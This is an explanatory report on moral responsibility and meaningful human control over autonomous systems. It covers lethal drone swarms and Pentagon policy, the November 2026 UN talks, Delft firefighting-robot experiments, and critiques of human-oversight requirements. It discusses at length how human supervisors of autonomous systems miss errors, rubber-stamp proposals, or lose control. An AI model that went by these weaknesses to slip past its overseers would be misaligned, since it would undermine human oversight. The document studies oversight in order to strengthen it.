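The second step is complicated because the engineers could predict roughly how often the drones would hit something civilian, even though they could not have predicted that one would hit this van. Similarly, an insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn, but not which ones. One of the main disagreements between Sparrow and his critics is whether that kind of knowledge is enough for blame.

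The seventh step is also open to doubt. A gust of wind can carry a well-aimed shell into a house, and few people think this makes all artillery unjust. Sparrow can reply that wind doesn't select anything, whereas the drone picked out the van and attacked it. But if a drone can't be blamed for anything, it is unclear why its "choice" should matter more than the wind.

### Four things that can go missing

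Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that discussions of the problem focus too much on blame. They distinguished four gaps, which have different causes and need different remedies.

The culpability gap is the one Matthias and Sparrow had in mind, and on the facts given, the farmer's death seems to be an example of it. But somebody would be to blame if the commander had ignored a phone call about people harvesting in the fields, or if the engineers had left civilian vans out of their tests.

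A moral accountability gap arises when the people involved can't explain to one another, or to those they harmed, why they acted as they did. The commander can explain why she chose the area and the time, but if the farmer's daughter asks why the drone attacked a van, the commander and the supervisor may both be unable to answer. Good records could narrow this gap even if nobody was to blame, provided that someone can use them to explain the reasons for the attack, since the daughter would learn little from a list of confidence scores.

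The public accountability gap concerns citizens and the institutions that act in their name. A parliament or a court may want to know who decided that the drones were good enough, and what error rate that person accepted. Secrecy alone can cause this gap, whatever the technology. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine isn't classified, but the department hasn't released it, and the only public version dates from 2018.

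Active responsibility concerns what people do before anyone dies. The engineers may assume that commanders will use the drones only where there are no civilians, while the commander assumes that the engineers have trained the drones to recognise civilian vans. Each may be conscientious and still leave the farmer's safety to the other. This gap seems the most useful to work on, because closing it could prevent the death and the remedy is fairly ordinary. Someone has to ask the engineers and the commander what each is relying on the other to do.

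### Did the commander accept the risk?

Sparrow anticipated the usual military answer, that a commander who sends a weapon accepts the risk that it will go wrong. Suppose the engineers told the commander that one strike in 200 would hit a civilian. If all twelve drones attack once, the chance of at least one such hit is about 6%. She can weigh that risk against the value of destroying the trucks, and the law of war requires her to, because attackers must take feasible precautions and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. She is to blame if she accepted the risk for a trivial gain.

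If she weighed it well, she is responsible for taking a reasonable risk, which isn't the same as being to blame for the farmer's death. Military law won't easily assign that blame. International criminal law can punish commanders for crimes by subordinates that they should have prevented, but a drone can't commit a crime.

The comparison with older weapons is also imperfect because a shell that misses usually lands near where the gunners aimed, so a commander can see which houses are in danger. A drone can strike anything in the area that it mistakes for a target, and the farmer died because his van resembled an army truck. The commander therefore needs to know what the drones confuse with targets, how often they are wrong, and where the engineers measured that error rate. A rate from an empty desert range is a poor guide to farmland at harvest time. Without that information, she hasn't knowingly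 accepted the risk, and blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone.

### Can a group be responsible when no member is?

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) treats responsibility for such weapons as collective and institutional. On this view, the people who design, buy, authorise and use a weapon take part in a joint undertaking, and each is jointly responsible with the others for its results. Sparrow considered the programmer, the commander and the machine separately, so he may have missed people who are jointly responsible.

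Sharing the blame works well when several people each fell slightly short. Perhaps the engineers tested the drones on too few civilian vans, the officials who bought them didn't ask about the testing, and the commander's staff relied on a week-old report. No single lapse would explain the death, but together they do. In the example as described, nobody fell short, and it is hard to see how blameless people could share any blame. The group can still share a duty to explain the death and to change the system afterwards.

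Joint responsibility can also be spread among so many people that nobody acts on it. To prevent that, an institution has to assign someone to check how the parts fit together. American policy partly does this by requiring senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, which gives investigators specific people to question.

The makers' share of the responsibility depends on how much control they keep. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which wanted its contract to rule out the use of its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth insisted on any use that the Pentagon considered lawful. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 then told agencies to use contract clauses to ensure that no company can disable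 or substantially alter an AI system they rely on, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The military has a good reason to want this, since no army wants a supplier to switch off its weapons during a war. But a company that discovered a dangerous fault after delivery could then only warn the government, and the officials who received the warning would bear most of the responsibility for what followed.

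### Is the gap worth accepting if fewer people die?

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that the crucial question about an autonomous weapon is whether it distributes risk fairly, in particular between soldiers and civilians, rather than who is responsible for what it does. They point to bridges, which people drive over knowing that a few will fail even when the engineers meet a reasonable standard. Such a failure may be nobody's fault.

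Suppose human crews kill ten civilians in every 1,000 strikes and swarms kill six. Choosing the crews because somebody can be blamed for their mistakes would kill four more civilians per 1,000 strikes. That would be hard to justify to the families of those four people, and it is a powerful objection to banning swarms solely because of the responsibility gap.

But commanders may order more strikes if swarms are cheap and put no soldiers at risk. If they ordered three times as many, deaths would rise from ten to 18. Danger would also have shifted from soldiers to civilians, which a test of fairness should detect. Anyone applying that test needs reliable figures for both swarms and human crews. Outsiders can't calculate them without knowing which attacks a human controlled, and an army that does know has reasons to keep the figures secret.

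Lower casualties also don't settle who should explain the remaining six deaths. Simpson and Müller themselves conclude that there is a public responsibility to regulate how such weapons are designed and made, so the government would still have much to answer for even if we accepted a culpability gap.

### Or is there no gap at all?

Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the problem looks insoluble only if responsibility means a single thing. People hold one another responsible by judging character, demanding reasons and imposing sanctions, and one of these may be appropriate when another is not. Someone can also take responsibility without being at fault, as a minister does when she resigns over a failure in her department. Tigard thinks we may even be able to hold machines responsible in limited ways, for instance by correcting them.

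Tigard's argument is right about much of what people want after a death. The farmer's daughter could receive an explanation, an apology and a promise that the army will ground the drones until they are fixed, even if nobody is to blame. But the paper's title goes further than the argument supports. If she wants the person who deserves blame for her father's death, and nobody does, telling her that responsibility has other forms doesn't give her what she asked for. And if taking responsibility is voluntary, an official can decline to do it, so the army would need a rule, made before the strike, about who must explain a wrongful killing and how soon.

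### When the behaviour comes from many drones

All these replies get harder to apply when the error arises from how the drones interact and not from a fault in any one of them. The Straits Times gives a simple example. Russian V2U attack drones have wings of different colours, which might set the order in which they attack. A red drone could take the most important target and an orange one the next, with the orange drone switching to the first target if it sees the red one miss. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn and lead its followers to do the same. Even with a rule this simple, a patch of smoke could redirect the attack in a way that nobody chose.

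The same thing can happen when drones identify targets. Suppose a drone over the farmland may attack only if it estimates at least a 90% chance that its target is military, and neighbouring drones combine their estimates. Three drones, starting from even odds, each estimate a 70% chance that the van is an army truck, so none of them would attack alone. If the software treats these estimates as independent evidence, it multiplies the three odds of 7 to 3 together and arrives at nearly 13 to 1, or about 93%, and one of the drones attacks. But all three run the same software and have seen the same tarpaulin from much the same angle, so the calculation counts what is really one estimate three times.

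An investigator could trace that death to whoever wrote the rule for combining estimates, or to whoever approved it without checking that the estimates were independent. So someone can sometimes be held responsible for behaviour that emerges from many drones. Finding the cause takes more work, though, because someone who examined only the drone that attacked would find nothing wrong with it.

Tracking, the condition that a system respond to the relevant human reasons, has to apply to the swarm as a whole. Testing one drone a thousand times would not reveal the error with the tarpaulin. A successful test with twelve drones also doesn't guarantee much about a hundred, because twelve drones form 66 pairs that can influence each other and a hundred form 4,950. A swarm can meet the tracking condition, but this can be assumed only for the sizes and surroundings in which someone has shown it.

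Tracing is easier to preserve than it first appears, because it requires someone to understand what the swarm can and can't do, not to predict each drone's path. Some limits can be built into every drone and hold regardless of what its neighbours do, such as a boundary it must not cross or a time after which it must not attack. An officer who understands those limits, and knows that she will have to answer for the result, may satisfy the tracing condition for those limits. But she doesn't satisfy it for the choice of targets if nobody knows how that choice changes with the number of drones.

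A person could confirm each target, as in the Ukrainian systems. If each confirmation takes 20 seconds, twelve targets take four of the commander's twenty minutes. A hundred would take 33 minutes, longer than the attack itself, so the army would need more supervisors or a smaller swarm. Jamming is a more serious obstacle, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't receive confirmation. It could return or land, but then the enemy could defeat the whole swarm with a jammer, so armies want drones that can finish an attack without human contact. A commander who allows this in an area where civilians might be present gives up human confirmation where it is most needed.

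### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has been a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the 2023 revision left it unchanged from 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for missing a chance to clear up the directive's ambiguities.

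There is a reasonable argument for the vagueness. In a paper for the UN talks in 2018, the American government argued that the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon and the setting, and it distinguished judgement from control. A person who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike has control but exercises hardly any judgement, while a commander who thinks hard about an area and a time limit may exercise a good deal of it without seeing the individual targets. This matters for proposals to use human confirmation as a safeguard, because the hundredth confirmation in half an hour may provide very little protection.

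The directive also sets requirements that are more specific than its best-known phrase. An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from its operator. The display must be easy for trained operators to understand and clearly show the system's status. These rules resemble tracking and tracing but differ in two important ways.

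Tracking covers moral reasons in general, whereas the directive refers mainly to what the commander and operator intend. Since the directive also requires them to follow the law of war, the two standards should usually agree. They differ when a lawful order overlooks something that ought to count, such as an unexpected school bus. The directive calls for testing in realistic conditions, but not for testing whether the weapon would respond to a reason its users hadn't thought of.

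Tracing requires one person to have both understanding and accountability, but the directive allows them to be divided between different people. It requires "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the AI, and people who authorise or use the weapon to take appropriate care. Everyone could therefore follow the directive without any one person meeting the tracing condition.

On the farmland, the commander's approval of an area for twenty minutes could satisfy the directive. If someone really understood the swarm, it might also satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition of meaningful human control, which also doesn't require a person to approve each strike. The two standards are therefore closer than the argument about wording implies, and neither limits the number of drones per person.

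The directive's exemptions may matter more than its wording. It requires senior review for most autonomous weapons but not for "semi-autonomous" ones, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. If a person selected the targets and the drones did the rest, Swarmer's system would probably need no senior review in the United States, however many drones it had. The exemption makes sense for a single guided missile but is riskier for a swarm, because selecting a "group of targets" across a wide area is close to approving attacks anywhere in it.

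The farmer's death would count as an "unintended engagement", which the directive is meant to make less likely. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined this as force that harms people or damages objects the operators didn't intend to target. But a policy for preventing such deaths doesn't settle who must explain one to the family.

A US Senate committee's June 2026 draft of the annual defence bill would require that people can supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the weapons record the data and logic behind their choice of targets (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses. These records would help most with the two accountability gaps. The draft assigns testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut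 by two-thirds, and the committee also urged the military to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, which gave it until 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. Mondaq suggests that the update could radically change the American approach, but the directive's phrase about human judgement is flexible enough that the Pentagon could change its practice considerably without rewording it.

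### Geneva, November 2026

Countries have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. The convention's seventh review conference began on 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November, after negotiators had spent the night arguing over a few words.

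Countries at UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed that a group of government experts would spend two years developing an international instrument and would recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN secretary-general had wanted finished by the end of 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The Ukrainian news report *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (LB.ua, 2026) lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one, even though the country has more reason than most to want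 swarms.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument remained possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. The experts have a text to build on because they agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, but armies now have two more years to buy weapons that a treaty might have restricted.

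The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The farmland swarm killed a person, but it was looking for trucks, so a ban on targeting people would not cover it. The ban on unpredictable weapons might, depending on how "unpredictable" is defined. If a weapon counts as predictable when its makers know its average error rate, the swarm could escape the ban. If they must also know what it confuses with a target, and how its behaviour changes as drones are added or lost, many swarms would be banned until someone had tested them much more. The experts could do a lot of good by writing the stricter definition into their text, whether or not the text becomes binding.

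Some observers and former officers think countries should prepare to negotiate a treaty outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). No single state could veto such a treaty, but the countries building the largest swarms would probably stay out of it, as the United States and Russia did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines.

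## Firefighting robots: testing designs that keep moral choices with the human

A commander may not have time to confirm every target in a twenty-minute drone attack. Fire crews are also short of time. Researchers at Delft University of Technology designed a way for a firefighting robot to make routine choices itself and leave the moral ones to its supervisor, then tried to measure how much control the supervisor had. Each participant worked with only one real or simulated robot, so applying the results to teams requires extrapolation.

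The fire department in Rotterdam sends robots into buildings that are too dangerous for people. Firefighters mostly steer such robots by remote control, which is hard to do through a camera in thick smoke. More autonomy would make this easier, but a search can involve choices such as whether to risk a firefighter's life to reach a victim. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, proposed that the robot should recognise such choices and pass them to a human. The paper reports an online discussion of about 90 minutes in which five experts considered how to measure human control, but it doesn't test the proposal on a robot. The experiments came later, in Verhagen's doctoral thesis, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026).

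### How the robot decides what to pass on

The robot scores each choice for moral sensitivity, roughly how much the choice could affect someone's welfare, rights or values. If the score is above a threshold, the supervisor decides. Otherwise, the robot does. The robot explains each allocation, and the supervisor can take a choice back or hand one over at any time.

To build the scores, Verhagen asked expert firefighters which features of a fire mattered most for four decisions. In a survey, 54 people then rated how morally sensitive they found various situations, and the researchers fitted a formula for each decision to 1,153 data points. When the robot finds a mildly injured person in a burning office, for example, someone has to choose between putting out the fire first and evacuating the victim first. On a scale from 0 to 6, the formula is:

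sensitivity = 2.20 + 0.31 × number of victims + 1.73 if nobody has found the source of the fire − 0.41 if smoke is spreading at normal speed − 2.22 if it is spreading slowly

With one victim, fast-spreading smoke and an unknown source, the score is 4.24. If someone finds the source, it drops to 2.51.

The survey also asked how comfortable people would be with a machine making each decision. On average, people became uncomfortable when a decision scored above 4.2. The researchers built two versions of the robot, with thresholds on either side of that score. The cautious version hands any decision scoring above 3.5 to the supervisor, while the more autonomous version hands over only those above 5.0. In the example with the victim, the cautious robot would leave the decision to the supervisor and the more autonomous one would make it itself.

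Setting the threshold is also a moral choice, and the designers make it once, for all fires. The formulas can also leave out things a firefighter would consider. The simulated victims included older and younger people, but none of the four formulas takes age into account. If a robot scores a choice too low, it doesn't send the supervisor a request, so she has to notice the problem herself.

The more autonomous robot can also hand over a decision at an awkward time. In the formula for sending a firefighter in to rescue someone, the score rises by 0.05 for every minute that passes. If the building is too hot and the victim is far from the source of the fire, the score is 4.22 when the building can burn for another 45 minutes before collapsing, and 5.22 when it can burn for 25. The robot would therefore keep this choice until about half an hour was left. The supervisor would then face the hardest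 version of the choice with the least time to find out what had happened, much as the pilots of Air France 447 got control of their aircraft back at the worst moment.

### Seventy-two people and one simulated robot

For the main experiment, Verhagen recruited 72 participants from the university and personal contacts. Each participant supervised both versions of the robot, one after the other, in simulated office buildings with fires and victims. A search lasted up to 15 minutes.

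A third of the participants got a basic explanation, which gave the situation, the options, the robot's allocation and the sensitivity score. Another third also saw how much each feature had raised or lowered the score. The rest saw the possible good and bad consequences of both options instead. The researchers wrote these consequences by hand before the study, which would be much harder to do for a real fire.

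| Measure | Cautious or more autonomous robot | Type of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's competence | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Trust in its morality | Higher for the cautious robot | No significant difference |
| Share of the robot's allocations that people left alone | Higher for the cautious robot | Lower when people saw consequences |
| Overall score for human control | 50.6% for the cautious robot, 46.9% for the other | No significant difference |
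| Share of victims rescued | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The last row is weak evidence that the design doesn't affect rescues, because the researchers had made the task achievable and most people rescued everyone.

People who were shown possible consequences took more choices back from the robot, though the overall association was weak. The pattern is still encouraging. With the more autonomous robot, they took back more choices as sensitivity rose above about 4.1, while people given other explanations intervened at much the same rate regardless of sensitivity. Seeing what could happen to a victim seems to have prompted people to step in where it mattered. A breakdown of the score did not have this effect, perhaps because it shows how the robot calculated the score but gives little information about the people in the building.

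Verhagen concludes that people prefer being more involved to giving the robot more autonomy. Participants agreed more with the cautious robot, which supports this, but their stated preferences are less convincing. The cautious robot left 71% of choices to the participant and the other robot left 19%, yet only 38 of the 72 participants noticed any difference. Of those 38, 22 preferred the cautious robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference. If so many participants missed such a large difference, a real supervisor could easily miss a change in the threshold after a software update.

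### What the control score contains

Verhagen's score for human control is the lowest of five measures, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1: how much control people felt they had, how much they knew about the situation, how much they knew about the robot's behaviour, how often they intervened correctly, and how morally responsible they felt. A score of 50% therefore means that a person's weakest measure was halfway up its scale, not that she had half of the control.

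Using the lowest value makes sense because one missing ability can make the others useless. A supervisor who understands everything but can't respond in time has little control. But the cause of a low score can be hard to see from the final number. Verhagen and colleagues describe an overloaded supervisor who scores zero for the ability to interact with the robot but well on everything else. An inexperienced colleague scores 2 on three separate measures. The overloaded supervisor has the lower final score, but her problem may be easier to fix, for instance by having the robot send fewer messages. The experts in the discussion wanted to see all the individual scores and rejected a pass mark.

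Part of the cautious robot's advantage comes from how the researchers defined a correct intervention. Because the researchers treated the cautious robot's allocations as correct, someone who never intervened would have got full marks on that measure. With the more autonomous robot, the same person would have lost marks for every choice scoring from 4.2 to 5.0 that they left alone. This measure was the weakest of the five in 19% of cases with the more autonomous robot and in only 1% with the cautious one. The definition is defensible, since a robot that needs less correction is easier to control, but it means the two final scores aren't directly comparable.

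The figure behind that measure is more useful than the score: when the more autonomous robot kept a choice that scored 4.2 or more, participants took it back only 27% of the time. They had a working override, were supervising one robot and knew that they were in a study. Verhagen admits that 4.2 is not an objective boundary, and some participants may have considered a choice and reasonably left it to the robot. Even so, if most people felt uneasy about machines making such choices, a supervisor who leaves nearly three quarters of those choices to the robot is not a reliable safeguard.

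### A real robot in a mock building

Verhagen also tested a small physical robot in a mock building made from moving boxes, with waste bins standing in for victims. The experiment compared steering by joystick with a system called TEAMS, in which the robot proposes three destinations, explains them with a map and a chart, and drives to the one the person picks. It did not involve passing on moral choices.

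Hardware problems limited the in-person test to four people. They crashed less often with TEAMS (a median of 0.5 times, against 3 with the joystick), but they explored 37.5% of the rooms, compared with 87.5% with the joystick, and found 33% of the victims, compared with 75%. They still valued the suggested destinations and found the joystick frustrating. With so few people, these numbers are unreliable, but the loss of coverage is too large to ignore when there are victims to find.

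Another 26 people watched videos of both systems. They rated TEAMS worse for workload, situation awareness and usability, and most preferred the joystick. An expert who had steered firefighting robots watched the same videos and preferred TEAMS, though he wanted the option of full manual control. The disagreement is a reason to be cautious about ratings from people who have never done the job, because steering looks easy when you watch someone else do it on a screen.

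### Measuring comprehension directly

The Delft researchers used Endsley's SAGAT test, pausing each search after five and ten minutes to ask eight multiple-choice questions, four about the situation and four about the robot's behaviour. Knowledge of the robot was most often the lowest of the five scores, in 39% of cases. A company could use that result to decide what to explain or teach, which it couldn't do with a rating of how well informed people felt.

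Besides being hard to use in the field, SAGAT can change what it measures, because people learn from the questions in the first pause what to watch for before the second. Someone may also remember where each robot is without knowing what any of them will do next.

An expert in a discussion that Verhagen and colleagues held suggested a way to test this. The researcher describes a situation, asks the supervisor what the robot will do, and then lets the robot act. The researcher needs to compare the supervisor's answers with chance, because a person who guesses between three destinations will be right a third of the time. The researcher also needs to compare them with a simple rule, such as predicting that the robot will go to the nearest unexplored office. The simulated robots usually did this, so someone could predict most of their movements without understanding how they treated victims.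 The most informative questions are about unusual cases, where the robot's behaviour differs from the rule.

To test whether the supervisor can use what she knows, the researcher deliberately makes the robot misjudge some choices and records whether she steps in. Suppose the robot keeps 20 sensitive choices it should have handed to her and correctly keeps 80 routine ones. If she takes back 12 of the 20, her hit rate is 60%. If she also takes back 12 of the routine ones, only half of her interventions were necessary. Both figures matter because a supervisor who takes back every choice has a perfect hit rate, but the robot saves her no work.

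This seems the best of the three tests for deciding whether someone can supervise safely, since it measures what she does about a problem. But it can overstate her vigilance, because a person who meets a planted failure every few minutes will keep looking for the next one, while a real supervisor may go weeks without seeing any. The reason for a miss also matters. The experts thought that a miss caused by overload showed a lack of meaningful control, and one said that a supervisor who had no way to notice a problem shouldn't be held responsible for missing it. Interviews after the test can help to distinguish these cases from simple inattention.

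### What a recent swarm study measured

*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes work on a much larger scale. In a simulated accident at a chemical plant, one person supervised 40 robots, which completed 41 tasks in 11 minutes. A language model proposed plans, and other software checked them against formal rules about the order of tasks, such as rescuing casualties before putting out minor fires.

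Eighteen volunteers, three of them with relevant expertise, planned both by hand and with the system. Chen and colleagues recorded workload, usability, heart rate, skin response, and the speed and quality of the plans. The abstract reports a 49% fall in "physiological stress", but in the results that figure comes from a workload questionnaire. The results also report a fall in stress of about 11% alongside the heart and skin readings. Both falls are plausible, because a system that does much of the planning should reduce effort.

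Neither measure shows whether the volunteers understood the plans. The quality score comes closer, because it compares a plan with one made by experts, but it rates the person and the software together. Non-specialists changed very little (0.3 interactions on average, against 1.1 for the experts) and still scored 9.0, compared with the experts' 9.8. A volunteer who approved good proposals without reading them would have done well on quality, workload and heart rate. The researchers could have tested understanding by slipping in a plan that followed every formal rule but was wrong for the situation, such as one that sent robots to a casualty another team had already rescued.

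The system is meant to limit human input to "sparse, high-level" guidance, but the person in the large simulation made 140 inputs in 11 minutes, or about one every five seconds. That leaves very little time to look at the swarm as a whole.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks that lawmakers ask for human oversight without checking whether people can provide it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He argued that people are generally unable to do what the policies require, such as spotting a bad recommendation and overruling it for the right reasons. They accept bad recommendations and also overrule good ones. The policies create a false sense of security, because an agency can adopt a poor algorithm on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes. When a mistake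 gets through, that person takes the blame instead of the officials and vendors who chose the system.

Such a policy creates in advance what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. It is also a reason to worry about Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective oversight but sets no test for whether oversight is effective.

The 27% figure from Delft fits Green's argument well. His own evidence comes mostly from officials who use tools such as risk scores and seldom find out whether they were right. A firefighter often sees the result within minutes, which should make it easier to learn when to trust a robot. But that advantage depends on practice, and someone supervising a dozen robots may never see the results of most of her decisions.

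The nominal overseers Green describes may not feel responsible either. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of how decision support affects overseers, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than participants who had a choice. Their feeling seems accurate. An employer who relies on such a person to prevent crashes is relying on someone who has no real control and doesn't think of herself as in charge.

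Green would still allow human involvement, but he would require an agency to show that its algorithm is suitable and that people can oversee it as planned, and then to submit the plan for public review. For a fire brigade, this would mean testing supervisors with planted failures before buying the robots, and publishing the share of failures they caught.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

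*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to answer Green by setting out what a person needs to be an effective overseer. She must have causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the system and the situation), self-control (the ability to direct her own actions and attention) and fitting intentions (the willingness to do the job properly). If any of these is missing, her oversight is ineffective, though some settings demand more power or knowledge than others.

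The firefighting design does best on causal power. The supervisor can reverse any allocation, and with one robot she usually has time to do so. With more robots, she takes longer to reach each one, and her causal power shrinks.

The design's main weakness is epistemic access. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the conditions to interface design, the overseer has to know the state of the system, how she can intervene and what the consequences would be. In the Delft experiment, many people didn't know how the robot behaved, and almost half missed the difference between the two versions. Explaining consequences probably helped people understand them, but it didn't raise the overall control score.

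The experiment provides little evidence about self-control, because participants worked for about an hour, including questionnaires, and nobody was tired, frightened or responsible for colleagues inside the building. Verhagen and colleagues note that either overload or underload could cause a supervisor to miss a moral choice. Very long operations, such as drone work after a disaster, can also wear down skill and attention.

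Fitting intentions are hard to test with these volunteers, because they had no reason to want a bad result. At work, a supervisor may know that a robot has made a bad choice and still not intervene because her manager complains about delays. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* suggests that interesting work may encourage good intentions, but a rule that protects supervisors from punishment for reasonable interventions would probably help more.

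These conditions describe what effective oversight requires, so they don't refute Green's claim that people seldom have it. They make his criticism easier to act on, because each failure can be traced to someone who could have prevented it. The employer should answer for giving the supervisor too many robots or too long a shift, and the designer for a display that hid the victim. The supervisor can fairly be blamed only if she had the power, knowledge and self-control, and chose not to use them.

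### What comprehension costs

In an earlier simulated search-and-rescue experiment, also with 72 people, Verhagen found that participants understood an agent better when it disclosed or explained what it was doing, and found no evidence that this increased their workload. But each participant was again working with only one agent. If forty robots each sent a message that takes five seconds to read, reading them all would take over three minutes.

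When Chen and colleagues removed human checking from their system, planning time fell from 15.2 seconds to 2.5. But plan quality also fell, from 9.8 to 5.9, and the swarm finished 57 tasks instead of 98. The checking was therefore worth the extra 13 seconds. Its benefit depends on how many mistakes there are to catch, and would shrink if the software made better plans by itself.

The reduction in robots per person depends heavily on whether the supervisor only answers requests or also checks the robots' own decisions. Neither group of researchers measured this, but the Delft percentages allow a rough estimate if we assume that each robot faces 12 choices in 15 minutes, and that the supervisor needs 20 seconds for each choice the robot passes on and 10 seconds to check each one it keeps.

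| | Cautious robots | More autonomous robots |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices passed to the supervisor | 71% | 19% |
| Most robots she can handle if she only answers requests | 5 | 20 |
| Most robots she can handle if she also checks the other choices | 4 | 6 |

The more autonomous design appears to quadruple the number of robots one supervisor can handle, but nearly all of that gain comes from her not checking. If she checks, she can handle six robots instead of four. These figures are upper limits because, like the simplest fan-out formula, they don't account for robots sometimes needing her at the same moment.

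An employer could reasonably have the supervisor check a sample of the choices that the more autonomous robots made without her. If she checked one in five, she could handle about 14 robots. She would miss most individual mistakes, but she could notice that the robots were misjudging a certain kind of victim and have someone correct the formula. That would protect people in later fires better than those in the current one. For choices that could kill someone, the cautious design, with four or five robots, is easier to justify.

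To reduce the workload of TEAMS, the fire expert suggested having one person navigate and another identify victims and obstacles, which would put two people in charge of one robot. That may be sensible inside a smoke-filled building, and it shows that some tasks are far from being manageable by one supervisor with forty machines.

### When a veto makes things worse

The experts who met with Verhagen and colleagues cared much more about misses, where the supervisor fails to step in when the robot is wrong, than about unnecessary interventions. One argued that unnecessary interventions don't really matter as long as there are no misses. That is true if the aim is only to keep the supervisor in control, but unnecessary interventions can matter when the aim is to get people out of a building.

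Suppose a robot makes the right choice 90 times in 100. Its supervisor corrects six of its ten mistakes and wrongly overrules five of its good choices, so together they get 91 right. The brigade then buys a robot that is right 98 times in 100. If she corrects and overrules at the same rates as before, they get about 94 right, which is worse than the robot would have done alone. This happens because she has fewer mistakes to correct and more good choices to wrongly overrule.

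Research on people and AI in general shows the same pattern. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A veto is therefore most useful for things that people judge better than the AI. These may include recognising a victim in thick smoke, which the fire expert preferred to leave to people because computer vision works badly there.

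Moral choices complicate the comparison because there may be no agreed right answer to count. Whether to send a firefighter in to reach a victim depends partly on facts, such as how long the roof will hold, and partly on how much danger to the firefighter is acceptable. The robot may estimate how long the roof will hold better than any person, but a human should be accountable for deciding how much danger is acceptable, even if a formula based on survey ratings would usually give the same result. The Delft design passes the whole decision to the supervisor, so when she makes the moral choice she can also overrule a good estimate of the roof. It would be safer for the robot to show its estimate and how often such estimates have been wrong, and to ask her only whether the risk is worth taking.

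A veto can also cause harm by delaying action. If a robot waits for an answer while its supervisor is busy with another robot, the fire keeps spreading, and the victim may be worse off than if the robot or the supervisor had made a mediocre choice at once. San Francisco's robotaxis had the same problem when they stopped at dark junctions to ask for confirmation. The brigade needs a rule for what the robot does when nobody answers, and the rule may differ from case to case. For instance, the robot might carry on evacuating a victim but never send a firefighter in. A senior officer should choose the rule before the fire and be ready to defend it afterwards, because the robot will follow it in some of the hardest cases without the supervisor's input.

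## Drone swarms in disaster response: what long supervision does to judgement

Participants in the Delft experiment supervised a firefighting robot for about an hour. After an earthquake, a supervisor may watch a drone swarm for a twelve-hour shift and may do that job for years. STEADFAST, a Dutch research project, is developing swarms for soldiers and first responders. According to the Dutch technology publication Computable, its leader is Marie Šafář Postma, a professor of computational cognitive science, and its partners include the Royal Netherlands Air Force and the defence company Thales. Longo's November 2026 report for the project is a narrative review, which selects and discusses other people's research, and it does not test swarms or supervisors. Its claims about long supervision are therefore hypotheses, some with much better evidence than others.

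### From a warm body to an icon

Suppose an earthquake strikes a city at night, and one person is supervising forty drones as they search for survivors. A man lies under a fallen balcony with only one arm exposed. Across the street, a woman with a broken wrist waves from a roof.

A drone's thermal camera detects the man's arm but not the rest of him, and it would miss anyone lying under thicker concrete. It also can't hear the neighbour shouting that a family lives in the basement.

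The drone then tries to assess his condition. In one experiment that Longo cites, heart-rate estimates from drone footage had an overall error of 14.3 beats per minute, and a third of the recordings gave no estimate. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone affected performance. An error of that size could make a heart rate of 128 look like 114, which would put the man below a cut-off of 120. Another system gives casualties instructions through a loudspeaker but can't pick up their replies, so a deaf person might seem unconscious. Most tests of such systems have used small samples, often healthy volunteers with simulated injuries, and real casualties will probably be harder to assess.

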